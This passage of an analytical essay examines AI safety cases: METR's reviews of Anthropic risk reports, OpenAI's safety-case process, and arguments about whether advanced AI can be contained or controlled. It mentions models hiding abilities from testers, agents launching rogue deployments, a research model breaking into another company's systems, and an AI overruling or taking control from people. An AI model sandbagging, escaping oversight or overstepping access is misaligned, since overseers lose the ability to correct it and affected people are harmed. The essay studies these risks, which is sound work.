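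Two of the smaller disputes show how hard the fourth step of an inability argument is. Anthropic had found that Opus 4 often made clear errors on long tasks. METR thought a much more expensive setup, such as a vote among 1,000 attempts, might make it reliable on hour-long software tasks. Anthropic had also argued that a scheming model would gain little by pretending to be weak, because the company would then use it less and give it fewer powers. METR replied that a model might benefit from hiding its abilities until a better opportunity came. METR didn't think either point made Opus 4 dangerous, but both would matter more for a stronger model.

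In March 2026 METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but said several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It had noticed some mildly misaligned behavior that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there might be more. METR also said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

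A model's record after release is reasonable evidence for someone reviewing its risk, but it can't help a company decide whether to release the model. It is also weak evidence about rare events. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no other knowledge who has seen four weeks without a catastrophe should put the chance of another four at only 50%.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, covered AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but that they lacked the means to make one very hard to stop. It expected that in the following months agents would become able to make such deployments substantially harder to stop.

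The most critical review was Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which assessed Anthropic's August report. The reviewers thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

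METR reached similar conclusions about a separate part of the reports about AI that automates research. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support its "very low" risk rating. In November, METR agreed that the risk from the July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

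METR seems to think that Anthropic's August rating was probably right but that the report didn't establish it. METR is persuaded mostly by the models' limited ability, which Anthropic can't expect to last.

### What happens as capability grows

An inability argument holds only while the AI remains unable to cause the harm. Suppose a certain harm requires a project that would take a skilled person 160 hours, and the best AI can manage projects of up to 10 hours. If that limit doubles every four months, it will reach 160 hours after four doublings, or 16 months. The argument could then support a claim about the next quarter with a comfortable margin, but not a claim about the next two years. If the doubling time falls to two months, the AI will reach 160 hours in only eight months.

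Anthropic's reports show how inability claims narrow. In October 2025 the company could argue that its best model was unreliable at almost any long and complex task. By February the main inability claim was that the model couldn't undermine one assessment, supported in part by its limited reliability on complex tasks. The August report's Claim 1 concerns only abilities that a model would use in secret, so it could be true even of a model that was excellent at nearly everything else.

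The narrower claim is also harder to test. Testers can find out whether a model can write a long program by asking it to write one, because it usually has no reason to fail on purpose. But a model that can deceive its testers might well hide that ability, and its test results would then look the same as those of a model without it. Testers can reduce this problem by training the model to try its best, but they then need evidence that the training worked.

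For a highly capable system, inability arguments can rule out few of the harms that a skilled person could cause, and for a superintelligence they would rule out even fewer. A superintelligence might still be unable to do some things because it lacked the necessary access, but that depends on its surroundings and the people who maintain them.

### What a rating of "low" rules out

Nobody can check the word "low" in a risk report the way they can check a numerical forecast. If it rains on a tenth of the days when a forecaster gives a 1% chance of rain, the forecaster is badly calibrated. But a year without a catastrophe is quite likely whether the yearly risk is 0.01% or 10%. Even a catastrophe would not prove the description wrong, because "low" does not mean impossible.

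The ratings "low" and "very low" are also easy to confuse. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected its published description of Claude Mythos 5, because the summary rated alignment risk as "low" while a later section rated it as "very low". Less than two months later, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported a change between the same two ratings as a sign of growing risk. In its October 2025 review, METR agrees in one place that the risk of catastrophic sabotage is "low" and in another that the risk from Opus 4's use inside Anthropic is "very low".

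A company could fix much of this by defining its verbal ratings as numerical ranges. If "low" meant between 0.1% and 1% over the next year, readers could compare it with other risks, add up several ratings, or ask what evidence supports the upper end. The figures would be rough, and a company might worry that they would look more scientific than they are. But people can't decide whether a risk is acceptable without some idea of its size, and whoever assigns a verbal rating must have at least a vague one.

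Cotra, who works at METR, argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions.

### Who checks the withheld evidence

Companies leave some evidence out of their public reports because it might reveal commercial secrets or help people misuse AI. Anthropic (2025) gave both reasons for the omissions in its first report. Readers then have to trust someone who has seen the omitted evidence.

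For that report, METR received the full text and internal materials, interviewed key employees and asked the company to confirm a list of important assumptions. It asked, for example, whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents it relied on. METR judged that the omissions were justified and that only a few affected its assessment, mainly those about how the models differed from earlier ones. For the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version.

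Withheld evidence can make a safety case look better or worse than the public version suggests. In October 2026, examples missing from the public August report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. Readers with only the published text could not have reached that conclusion.

The same review was also limited because it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and because Anthropic had the right to block the review's publication or remove any part of it. METR says it changed none of its conclusions and Anthropic removed nothing, which is reassuring about this review. But readers would be less likely to hear about a review that a company had blocked.

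METR is similarly frank about the limits of its *Frontier Risk Report*. Each of the four companies could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its private information. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it says its need for good relations with the companies affected some of its decisions.

Access has since improved. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR staff almost the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. METR's November review of automated research drew on extensive private data. Anthropic could still remove private information from the review, but METR could disclose any removal and whether it affected the support for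 an important finding. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as outside groups and includes rules on conflicts of interest and publication.

Cotra would go further and have evaluators publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outside scientists would still have to trust that evaluators weren't lying, but they could judge the reasoning and tell a thorough evaluator from one that was too friendly to the company. Some evidence will have to stay private for good reasons, and where a safety case relies on that evidence, the public can at most assess the evaluators.

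### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI moved toward safety cases after several incidents with its models, including one in July 2026 in which a research model broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, states that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

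According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the guidelines have a second member of staff write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety case and separately estimates the risk. The training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can stop the training run. The company should also have a plan ready to pause all training that depends on the case if someone finds a new problem that might invalidate it.

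In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* made safety cases part of the company's process, along with one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. Each review covers both the model and its safeguards, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If the evidence isn't good enough, OpenAI may pause training or withhold the model from release. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees these decisions.

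This approach connects the argument to a decision, which a risk rating alone doesn't do. The plan to pause when a case becomes invalid is especially useful for inability arguments, since a new model or better tools can suddenly undermine them. The strictness of the process will depend on how much evidence the reviewers demand. The people who write the case, dissent from it and can veto it all work for the same company, which wants to release its models, so they may share assumptions that an outsider would question.

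### Whether an imperfect argument is worth having

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) gives the main defense of the method, which is that once a developer writes down why it thinks a system is safe, both the developer and outsiders can find weaknesses in the reasoning. There is good evidence that this happens. METR's comments on drafts of the first Anthropic report identified 17 minor and 6 significant problems, about twice as many as remained in the final review. Bowman and colleagues say writing the report and working with reviewers led them to revise their account of the threats substantially and to change how the company trains its models. Barrett and colleagues could identify the vague terms in DeepMind's argument only because DeepMind had published it.

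An imperfect argument can also do harm if it persuades people to accept a risk they would otherwise have refused. A report of nearly 200 pages, like Anthropic's in August, may reassure readers by its length alone. The defense of such arguments is therefore strongest when the alternative is releasing the same system with no written argument, and much weaker when the alternative is waiting.

Cotra worries that people are discussing how to audit safety cases before anyone has enough evidence to put in them. She would rather outside researchers investigate the open questions in many ways than try to prove or disprove the claims in a company's document. But a good safety case could help them choose what to investigate by identifying the facts its conclusion depends on. METR criticized Anthropic's first report for not making this clear enough, and wanted it to specify which evidence, had it come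 out differently, would have changed the conclusion. RobotCorp could do this for its code checks by stating in advance that the agent may not merge code if the checks miss more than 2% of the planted bugs.

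## Whether a weak safety claim still needs control

METR's reviewers thought the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Once an AI can do almost anything a skilled person can, something else has to keep a safety claim true. The obvious candidate is control, meaning influence that keeps outcomes within a chosen set. Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen argue that even the weak claim that an AI won't eventually kill everyone requires more control than anybody could have. If they are right, choosing a weak definition of safety doesn't make a claim easier to establish.

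### The argument for uncontainability

In *The Control Problem* (2023), Ellen explains an argument learned from Landry. It concerns machinery that learns, and that runs, repairs and replaces its own parts without help from people. RobotCorp's agent is a long way from this, because people build and maintain the computers it runs on. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People can survive only while conditions on Earth stay within certain limits. An AI is therefore safe, even in the weakest sense, only if its effects leave those conditions within the limits.
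2. Keeping the effects within limits takes a feedback loop. Something has to detect what is happening, model it, simulate what will follow, compare that with what people need, and correct the course.
3. The loop would have to cover more effects than any such loop can.
4. So nobody can give a sound guarantee that the chance of human extinction stays below a chosen figure.

Ellen calls this conclusion "uncontainability". Other writers use the word for the difficulty of confining an AI or, as Alfonseca and colleagues do, of blocking every harmful program. In Ellen's sense, an unconfined AI would still be containable if someone could put a reliable upper limit on the risk.

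To support the third premise, Ellen lists limits on each step of the loop. Sensors pick up only some of what happens. A machine's model of the world is simpler than the world itself. A simulation may run more slowly than the events it is meant to predict, and a correction always comes after some delay. Ellen adds that the losses compound. If each of the five steps dealt properly with 90% of the dangerous effects that reached it, the whole loop would deal with only 0.9^5, or about 59%.

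Landry makes much the same case in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181*. He argues that people can't always know a system's inputs, model its workings, predict its outputs, judge whether those outputs are safe, or constrain what it does. He says safety requires all five abilities. He draws on Rice's theorem for some of these limits and on quantum physics for others.

A bounded safety claim doesn't require a control loop that always works, just as it doesn't require a universal checker. A smoke alarm misses some fires, but it can still bring a family's risk of dying in a fire below a chosen figure.

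Ellen is more careful on this point, accepting that every method of control is incomplete and asking whether the amount of control that is possible exceeds the amount that is necessary. That seems the right question, but answering it requires estimates of both amounts, which Ellen's post doesn't give. *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability* describes a project, led by Ellen, to turn the argument into mathematics. According to the description, nobody has constructed a theorem in mathematical notation that proves uncontainability from premises known to be true of the world. One of the collaborators is Anders Sandberg, a co-author of *Probing the Improbable*.

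Uncontainability concerns only what people can show, so everyone might survive even if it is true. Ellen argues separately that extinction would follow. That argument, called substrate-needs convergence, depends on how self-sustaining machines would change over time.

### Who controls what

Ellen borrows a definition of control from Brcic and Yampolskiy. One system controls another if it can influence it so as to bring about the states it wants. The definition doesn't specify who is in control of what, and arguments about AI move between three possibilities:

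- *People control the AI.* They can give it instructions, correct it and switch it off.
- *The AI controls its own effects.* It notices, say, that one of its factories is poisoning a river, and stops the leak.
- *Fixed limits restrict what the AI can do.* Nobody steers anything at the time, but a motor is too weak or a wall too thick for the harm to happen.

W. Ross Ashby's textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) distinguishes a controller, who chooses the target, from a regulator, which keeps the outcome on target when something disturbs it. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20 °C is a controller, and the thermostat is a regulator. A controller with a perfect regulator has complete control over the outcome. But if the dial jams at 20 °C, the thermostat will keep regulating the room's temperature with nobody in control of it. Similarly, an AI might keep the Earth fit for people long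 after they had lost all control over the AI.

Ashby also compares two ways to survive an attack. A tortoise's shell blocks a bite without any information about the attacker, while a fencer without armor has to watch the opponent closely and parry each thrust. Ellen's loop of detecting, modeling, simulating, comparing and correcting is like the fencer's defense. The premise that safety requires such a loop overlooks defenses that, like the shell, work without information about the threat.

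Yampolskiy's work is mostly about people controlling AI. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) illustrates four types of control with the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!"

| Type of control | What the car does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway | The passenger |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the shoulder | The passenger decides to stop, and the car decides where |
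| Aligned | Works out that the passenger probably needs a restroom, and pulls in at the next rest stop | The car, guided by what it thinks the passenger wants |
| Delegated | Doesn't wait for an order, and stops at the gym because a workout would do the passenger good | The car |

The passenger has less control further down the table, but isn't necessarily in more danger. The car that obeys most literally is the most likely to cause a crash. Yampolskiy concludes that people can keep control or hand it to the AI, but neither choice gives them both control and safety.

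His argument against explicit control is a paradox. If an obedient AI is ordered to "Disobey!", obeying the order means disobeying it, and disobeying it means obeying it, so no machine can follow every possible order. This is correct, but it has little to do with survival, because a car that keeps driving when told "Disobey!" hasn't hurt anyone.

The implicit and aligned types matter more, since most developers are aiming for something like them. A summary of the paper by von Wendt and Ellen dismisses both in one sentence because each trades some control for some safety and guarantees neither. A reader objected that this doesn't support the claim that nothing between the two extremes could work. The objection is a good one, especially when the safety claim is weak and so requires neither perfect obedience nor perfect safety. A commenter on *Is AI Alignment Impossible* argues that Yampolskiy's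 idea of control is too strong if all we want is a good future. That idea rules out, for example, an AI that overrules people on behalf of wiser versions of themselves.

Yampolskiy accepts that losing control to an AI "doesn't necessarily mean existential risk", only that people are no longer in charge. An AI with delegated control could keep everyone alive for a thousand years and make sure they exercise, and it would be safe by Landry's definition. The weakest safety claims can therefore be true even if people are not in control.

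### Four ways a weak claim could be true

People could survive without being in control if something else kept them alive. At least four things could do this, alone or together.

| Why people survive | Who exerts control | What evidence would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is unable to kill everyone | Nobody, while its abilities stay the same | Tests of its abilities |
| Something outside the AI prevents it | The people who build and maintain the barrier | Inspections, proofs, and attempts to get past the barrier |
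| The AI steers its effects away from disaster | The AI | Evidence about both its aims and its skill |
| The AI's effects have no tendency toward disaster | Nobody | A well-tested theory of its long-term effects, or a very long record |

A weak safety claim can hold because the system is incapable of the harm. A tic-tac-toe program can't wipe out humanity, even if nobody supervises it. Over a long period, though, someone has to make sure that nobody replaces it with a more powerful system under the same name. The evidence for such a claim is an inability argument, which gets weaker as the AI becomes more capable.

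*Outside constraint.* A barrier gives people indirect control over an AI. They choose what it blocks, and it then works without anyone watching the AI. Engineers can often prove things about a barrier that they could not prove about the AI behind it, as Moon and Varshney did for a small agent framework.

How far this helps depends on how much the AI already does. Carlsmith describes cases ranging from an AI that a laboratory keeps in a high-security environment and uses only for safety tests, to a world where people have voluntarily let AIs run the companies, governments, courts and armies. A barrier is realistic in the first case, but it is hard to say what one would look like in the second. The machinery in Landry and Ellen's argument is further along still, since it runs its own mines, chemical plants and chip factories.

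Yampolskiy writes that researchers generally regard restrictions on what a superintelligence can do as temporary measures at best. That would be a serious problem for a claim about the next thousand years, but much less of one for RobotCorp's claim about the next quarter.

People might survive because the AI itself steers events toward that outcome. In this case there is plenty of control, but the AI has it. Establishing the safety claim would then require showing that the AI aims for people to survive and is able to make that happen. If there were a 99% chance that it had the right aims, and a 99% chance that an AI with those aims would succeed, the chance that people would be safe for this reason would be about 98%. Evidence about the AI's aims is harder to get than evidence about its abilities, because a scheming AI could fake evidence about its aims.

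An AI might have no tendency toward harm, meaning its effects would never add up to a disaster. It might use little energy and spend its time on mathematics, or the machines might leave Earth. Mitchell, a commenter on Ellen's post, pointed out that they would have the rest of the solar system to work with. Ellen replied that some machines would stay even if others left, much as the members of an invasive species in Australia wouldn't all move to another island.

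A good record is poor evidence that an AI will avoid disaster for much longer than it has been observed. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, someone who has watched an AI for ten years without a disaster, and knows nothing else about it, should give it only about a 1% chance of going another thousand years without one. Only a good theory of how the AI affects the world could justify much more confidence, and nobody has such a theory for machines that don't exist yet.

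These cases show that Landry and Ellen's second premise is false as a claim about what survival requires. People could survive because a barrier that collects no information protects them, because the AI is too weak, or because they are lucky.

The premise is much more plausible as a claim about what it takes to *show* that people will survive. A boat with no rudder might drift for a year on a lake full of rocks without hitting one, in which case the claim "this boat won't hit a rock this year" was true all along. To know that in advance, a passenger could work out the boat's path from a complete chart of the rocks, winds and currents, drop an anchor, or have a rudder fitted and hire a pilot who can see the rocks and steer around them.

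With a pilot steering, nobody has to predict the currents. Similarly, with a thermostat, someone can promise that a room will be warm tomorrow night without knowing the weather, as long as the heater is powerful enough for the coldest night that could reasonably occur. In a complicated world, relying on feedback instead of a forecast greatly reduces how much people need to know.

Even if a weak safety claim can be true without control, establishing it may still require control. This is most likely when an AI is too capable for an inability argument to apply, acts too widely for a barrier to contain it, and acts too unpredictably for a theory to cover it. The machinery that Landry and Ellen have in mind meets all three conditions. For RobotCorp's agent, however, engineers can still inspect the anchor.

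### How much control Ashby's law requires

The heater has to be powerful enough for the coldest night. Ashby's law of requisite variety is the general version of this requirement. "Variety" means the number of different things that can happen, or that a regulator can do.

Ashby explains the law as a game. First a disturbance occurs. The regulator sees it and picks a response, and a table then gives the outcome for that combination. Suppose there are 1,024 possible disturbances and 16 possible responses. Suppose also that no single response ever turns two different disturbances into the same outcome. The argument is then short:

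1. For any one response, a given outcome can result from at most one disturbance.
2. There are 16 responses, so a given outcome can result from at most 16 disturbances.
3. The 1,024 disturbances must therefore lead to at least 1,024/16 = 64 different outcomes, however cleverly the regulator plays.

If the regulator always gave the same response, there would be 1,024 outcomes. To force the same outcome every time, it would need at least 1,024 responses. Engineers often count variety in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. With 10 bits of disturbance and 4 bits of response, the outcome has at least 6 bits of variety.

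The regulator also needs enough information to choose the right response. One of Ashby's exercises concerns a general facing ten enemy divisions, each of which can vary its movements by a million bits a day. The general has ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day at two bits a letter. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, against the enemy's 10 million, so the general can't counter every movement. A few people overseeing thousands of fast AI agents would be in a similar position.

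Ellen cites the law as one of the limits on control. The world can disturb people's living conditions in more ways than any machine has responses, but that alone does not settle the matter. Generals win battles with far less information than they would need to counter every move, and the law allows this for two reasons.

Many outcomes may be acceptable. Ashby's law of requisite variety limits how few outcomes a regulator can leave, but it doesn't imply that any of them are bad. If people can survive all 64 outcomes in the example, the regulator has succeeded. Ashby defines survival as staying within a set of states. For example, a mouse that loses an ear while escaping a cat has still survived.

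With 1,024 disturbances, a regulator that has to keep the outcome within a set of *s* acceptable ones needs at least 1,024/*s* responses:

| Acceptable outcomes | Fewest responses that could be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 |
| 16 | 64 |
| 64 | 16 |
| 512 | 2 |

A weaker definition of safety makes more outcomes acceptable, so it lowers the minimum amount of control needed. This counts against the idea that a weak claim is as hard to keep true as a strong one. Meeting the minimum doesn't guarantee safety, though, because a regulator with enough responses may still have the wrong ones.

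The other reason is that the world absorbs many disturbances by itself. If each response turned 64 different disturbances into the same outcome, then 16 responses could in principle be enough to force a single outcome every time, because 64 × 16 = 1,024. Ashby gives a more general formula that allows for this. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* (2001), an article by Heylighen and Joslyn on a reference site about cybernetics, calls the effect buffering and writes the formula as

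V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

Here V(E), V(D) and V(R) are the varieties of the outcomes, disturbances and responses, measured in bits, and K is the variety that buffering removes. Heylighen and Joslyn point out that a popular version of the law, in which a controller always needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces, "does not hold in general". Their example is a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movement. It still finds food and avoids poisons in surroundings far more complicated than itself.

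None of this shows that an AI's effects *are* controllable. Ashby's law is a mathematical result about tables, and he stresses that we can learn what a particular table contains only by experiment. Nobody has the table for a self-sustaining AI and the planet Earth. Landry and Ellen's claim that the AI's effects would exceed what any loop could handle is a prediction about this missing table. It may be correct, but it doesn't follow from the law.

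Mitchell put a similar point to Ellen. It seemed to him "just contingent" whether an intelligent system can manage its own effects, since this would be possible for some minds in some worlds and not for others. Small worlds where control succeeds are easy to invent, and Ashby's book contains several. Ellen replied that the real world has a "fundamental inequality": an AI's control signals are a tiny part of its physical effects, and the share of those effects that it can control shrinks as it gains parts.

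### Which effects a controller can ignore

The share of effects under control may be the wrong thing to measure. One of Ashby's examples is a laboratory water bath that a thermostat keeps between 36 and 37 °C. A liter of water contains about 3 × 10^25 molecules, all colliding in ways nobody could predict. The thermostat measures only the temperature and turns a heater on or off, without tracking any of the molecules. In a bigger bath, it would control a smaller share of what the molecules do, but the water would be just as warm.

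By the same reasoning, an AI would need to track only the effects of its actions that threaten people's survival. It could monitor just the temperature, air, water and food supply.

Ellen considers temperature a misleading example because it is easy to measure, unlike many other conditions people depend on. An effect that looks irrelevant now can also grow to matter later. If nobody can tell in advance which effects are dangerous, the AI can't identify which are safe to ignore.

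In 1928, chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for use in refrigerators. They seemed ideal because they were neither poisonous nor flammable. Nobody at the time would have thought a refrigerator company should monitor ozone, but in 1974 two other chemists worked out that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light.

Ellen's reply is therefore strong on the difficulty of making a list but weaker on the growth of small effects. Ellen relies on chaos theory, which deals with systems where a tiny change at the start can make a large difference later. But the details of such a system can be unpredictable while its overall behavior stays within narrow limits. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next year, but the temperature there certainly won't reach 80 °C. The molecules in the water bath also move chaotically.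 To threaten survival, a small effect has to grow enough to push some vital condition out of its range before anyone notices and responds.

That makes the speed of the warning important. A thermostat acts only after the water has begun to cool, which is good enough because slightly cool water does no damage. Ashby notes that a mouse has to react sooner, to the cat's approach, because reacting to its claws would be too late. CFCs were more like the cooling water, because they thinned the ozone layer gradually. Scientists had time to measure the thinning, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut CFC production. Nobody had foreseen this effect, but people survived it because the feedback loop, though slow, was faster than the damage.

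An AI that ran most of the world's industry could test that speed much more often. Suppose it introduced 10,000 new substances and processes a year, and each had a one in a million chance of being lethal to everyone without giving a usable warning. The total risk would be about 1% a year, or 63% over a century. If the chance were one in 100 million, the risk over a century would be about 1%. The two cases would look the same for a long time. Landry and Ellen's conclusion would be far more convincing if they could give a reason to expect the higher chance, and the same is true of their critics and the lower one.

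### An aligned AI that guards the claim itself

So far the AI has been a source of disturbances that somebody has to manage. Tamsin Leake, in comments under Ellen's post, argued that the right AI would manage them itself. Leake makes three claims:

1. An AI that was intelligent and aligned enough would recognize human extinction as a bad outcome and do its best to prevent it. If there were no other way, it would shut down itself and every other AI.
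2. With enough ability, its best would be good enough.
3. People can build an AI that is both aligned and able enough before it does large-scale damage that nobody can reverse.

Leake expects such an AI to become a "singleton", an AI so dominant that it has no serious rivals. It could then decide how the world's machinery developed, and competition between machines would have no influence on that development.

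Ellen answered that this assumes an AI can control its long-term effects, which is the point in dispute. Good intentions don't guarantee that control, just as wanting to avoid the rocks doesn't guarantee that a ship's captain can see them.

Leake replied that the first AI wouldn't have to manage the world. Its only action could be to design a second AI with great care. The second AI would store its own code with so much error correction that practically nothing would ever corrupt it, and it would then steer the world. Ellen thought this treated error correction as magic, and said that anyone who wants to stake all life on such a design has the burden of proof.

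Part of Leake's reply is well supported. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved that a message can be sent over an unreliable channel with as few errors as desired if the channel has enough spare capacity. An AI could therefore probably preserve an exact copy of its code and goals for a very long time. But an exact copy of a program can still do the wrong thing in a new situation. Ariane 5's guidance software was faithfully copied from Ariane 4, where it had worked, but it failed on the new rocket. Error correction therefore doesn't address Ellen's main worry, which is what the code will do in a world that its designer didn't foresee.

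Leake's most useful suggestion is probably that the AI be willing to shut down. An AI that can stop only has to recognize that it is losing control while stopping would still help. This is much easier than controlling all its effects forever, though not trivial. Some effects continue after their cause is gone, as CFC damage to the ozone layer does after emissions end, and by the time the AI shuts down, people might depend on it for food and power. Shutting down also does little good if another AI with fewer scruples keeps running.

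A commenter on Ellen's LessWrong post proposed giving an AI a goal with an exact mathematical definition and letting it do whatever the goal requires. The commenter argued that this method of alignment involves no feedback loop. Ellen disagreed, because the AI would still have to observe and correct its effects on the world. Both were right, in different senses of control, since people would not correct the AI but it would still have to correct its own effects.

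The commenter said that a superintelligence would be good enough at correcting its errors, and Ellen asked how anyone could know that enough correction would be possible. Neither side had a quantitative answer. Anyone who relies on a safety claim has to provide the evidence for it, so the claim that an aligned AI would keep people safe is not established while that question stays open. Uncontainability isn't established either, because it is the much broader claim that no evidence could ever be good enough.

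### Safety from options and motives together

Carlsmith's definition of safety does not require people to stay in control of AI. Although it uses the phrase "loss of control", it rules out only domination by rogue AIs. People who lived alongside powerful, law-abiding AI citizens would be safe in Carlsmith's sense, even if nobody gave the AIs orders.

Carlsmith mentions a suggestion that "control" might be a better word than "safety" for what he means. One drawback is that some researchers use "control" more narrowly, to mean ensuring that an AI doesn't have the option of causing a catastrophe. Carlsmith thinks safety can come from an AI's options and motives in combination, so limiting its dangerous options can make up for imperfect motives, and vice versa.

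Combining control with a weak safety claim can greatly reduce risk. Suppose RobotCorp's safeguards leave the agent some way to cause serious harm in 1% of quarters, and the agent would use it 1% of the time. The chance of harm from this source is then 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000 a quarter. Relying on the safeguards or the agent's motives alone would leave a risk a hundred times as high. But the calculation holds only if the 1% estimate for motives is accurate. If the agent is scheming, it will look for such opportunities and use any it finds, so the risk goes back up to at least 1%. RobotCorp would have to include the chance of scheming in its estimate, and could rely on the agent's motives only as far as the evidence about them allowed.

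Carlsmith also distinguishes three ways to escape failure, each relying on a different kind of control. People can *avoid* the problem by not building superintelligent agents, which requires them to control one another. They can *handle* it by building such agents but using them only for limited tasks, such as mathematical research, or in very restrictive environments. This relies mostly on fixed limits. Or they can *solve* it by becoming able to use the agents' main abilities safely, which probably depends a good deal on the agents' motivations. Carlsmith would like people to solve the problem, but he thinks they should be willing to give up some of the benefits of superintelligence if safety requires it.

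He has another reason not to treat more control as always better. He thinks advanced AIs might well be moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter for their own sake. If they are, many of the methods for restricting, monitoring and altering them could be seriously wrong. He assumes people should at least know how to prevent AIs from going rogue, but he treats how much control they ought to use as a separate question. If developers could establish the same safety claim with looser restrictions, they would have a moral reason to choose them.

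## Whether a claim that holds today can keep holding

RobotCorp can retest its agent after each update because people decide when to install updates. An AI capable of self-modification (changing its own code, weights or hardware, or building its successor) might change many times a day. Any of those changes could undo whatever made the previous version safe.

In 2006 Yudkowsky described what someone would have to prove to show that nobody could make such an AI safe. Ellen quotes the passage in *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’*, an essay on how machines might evolve. The proof would have to establish at least one of two things:

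- The AI can't change or copy itself many times while its way of making decisions stays knowably stable.
- The AI's decisions can't stay knowably tied to the results its programmers wanted while its picture of the world changes.

In both cases Yudkowsky's standard is a "bounded low cumulative failure probability", meaning that the total risk from all the changes must be low but needn't be zero. A proof that perfect safety is impossible, or that no checker can work on every program, therefore doesn't show that his standard can't be met.

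Yudkowsky had already described the opposite task in a mailing-list post, *Technical definitions of FAI*. He wanted a self-improving AI that could prove it would stay within an invariant, a property that every later version keeps. He listed turning human intentions into such a property as a separate problem, and intending something good as another.

### Whether safety survives the next change

Gumbau Mezquita treats self-modification as a fixed rule that turns any program into its next version. He proves that for many such rules, no algorithm can tell for every program whether the change will alter its safety status. The result applies Rice's theorem to whether a program keeps its safety status, rather than to whether it is safe.

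Suppose a program runs another program, M, in isolation and then prints "hello". The first program is harmless whatever M does. Now suppose the rule for making the next version replaces the printing step with one that erases the company's files. The new version will erase the files if and only if M halts. No algorithm can always predict the effect of this change, even when every current version is known to be harmless, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem.

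Gumbau Mezquita's theorem is too weak to support his conclusion that only a system whose behavior has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. He classes such systems as narrow AI. In his own illustration, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and the change leaves it able to answer at most one. Anyone who knows that a program is safe now can therefore correctly predict that the next version will be unsafe. The theorem still applies, but only because it also covers programs that were unsafe to begin with.

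A bigger limitation is that the theorem puts no restrictions on how the AI can change. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the impossibility result may no longer apply if the AI can make only a small set of permitted changes. He also discusses requiring the AI to prove that its actions are safe, which would rule out some safe actions because their proofs would be too long.

RobotCorp could do this with the program that sends its agent's mail. The agent may propose any new version, but a fixed checker installs it only if it comes with a proof that it never sends mail to an unapproved address. The original version obeys this rule and so does every version the checker accepts, so the rule holds however many times the program changes. The program's behavior can keep changing in other ways, such as getting faster or supporting new file formats.

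Gumbau Mezquita could reply that such a system isn't fully general, because he reserves that term for systems with unrestricted self-modification. But people do most of the tasks that define a highly capable system without being able to rewrite their own brains, so it isn't obvious that an AI would need more freedom to modify itself than they have.

The checker also has to finish before the new version starts work. Otherwise, as Gumbau Mezquita points out, an unchecked version acts until the check is done. RobotCorp avoids this by making its agent wait, which a company racing its competitors might be reluctant to do.

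He writes that the result implies only that no algorithm can certify once and for all that self-modifying systems will stay safe, not that they are unsafe. This is well short of the proof Yudkowsky described, which would have to rule out every design, including those that change only in provable ways.

### Who checks the checker

A safety claim is harder to maintain if the checker can change too. Suppose an AI wants its successor to take over approving changes, and the successor will approve whatever it can prove safe. The AI then has to show that the successor's proofs are reliable. By Löb's theorem, a consistent system of ordinary mathematics can prove "if S is provable in this system, then S is true" only for statements S that it can already prove. So the AI can't prove that its own proofs are reliable in general, and it can't prove this for a successor that uses the same axioms.

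The AI could trust a successor that used slightly weaker axioms, but then each generation would reason a little less powerfully than its parent. Another option, suggested in Yudkowsky's mailing-list post, is to prove that the AI is stable if the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent, which hardly any mathematician doubts. The designers can also keep the checker fixed and let everything else change. Later work connected with MIRI looked for ways around Löb's theorem, though Yudkowsky accepted that its formal results did not apply directly to an AI that reasons with probabilities.

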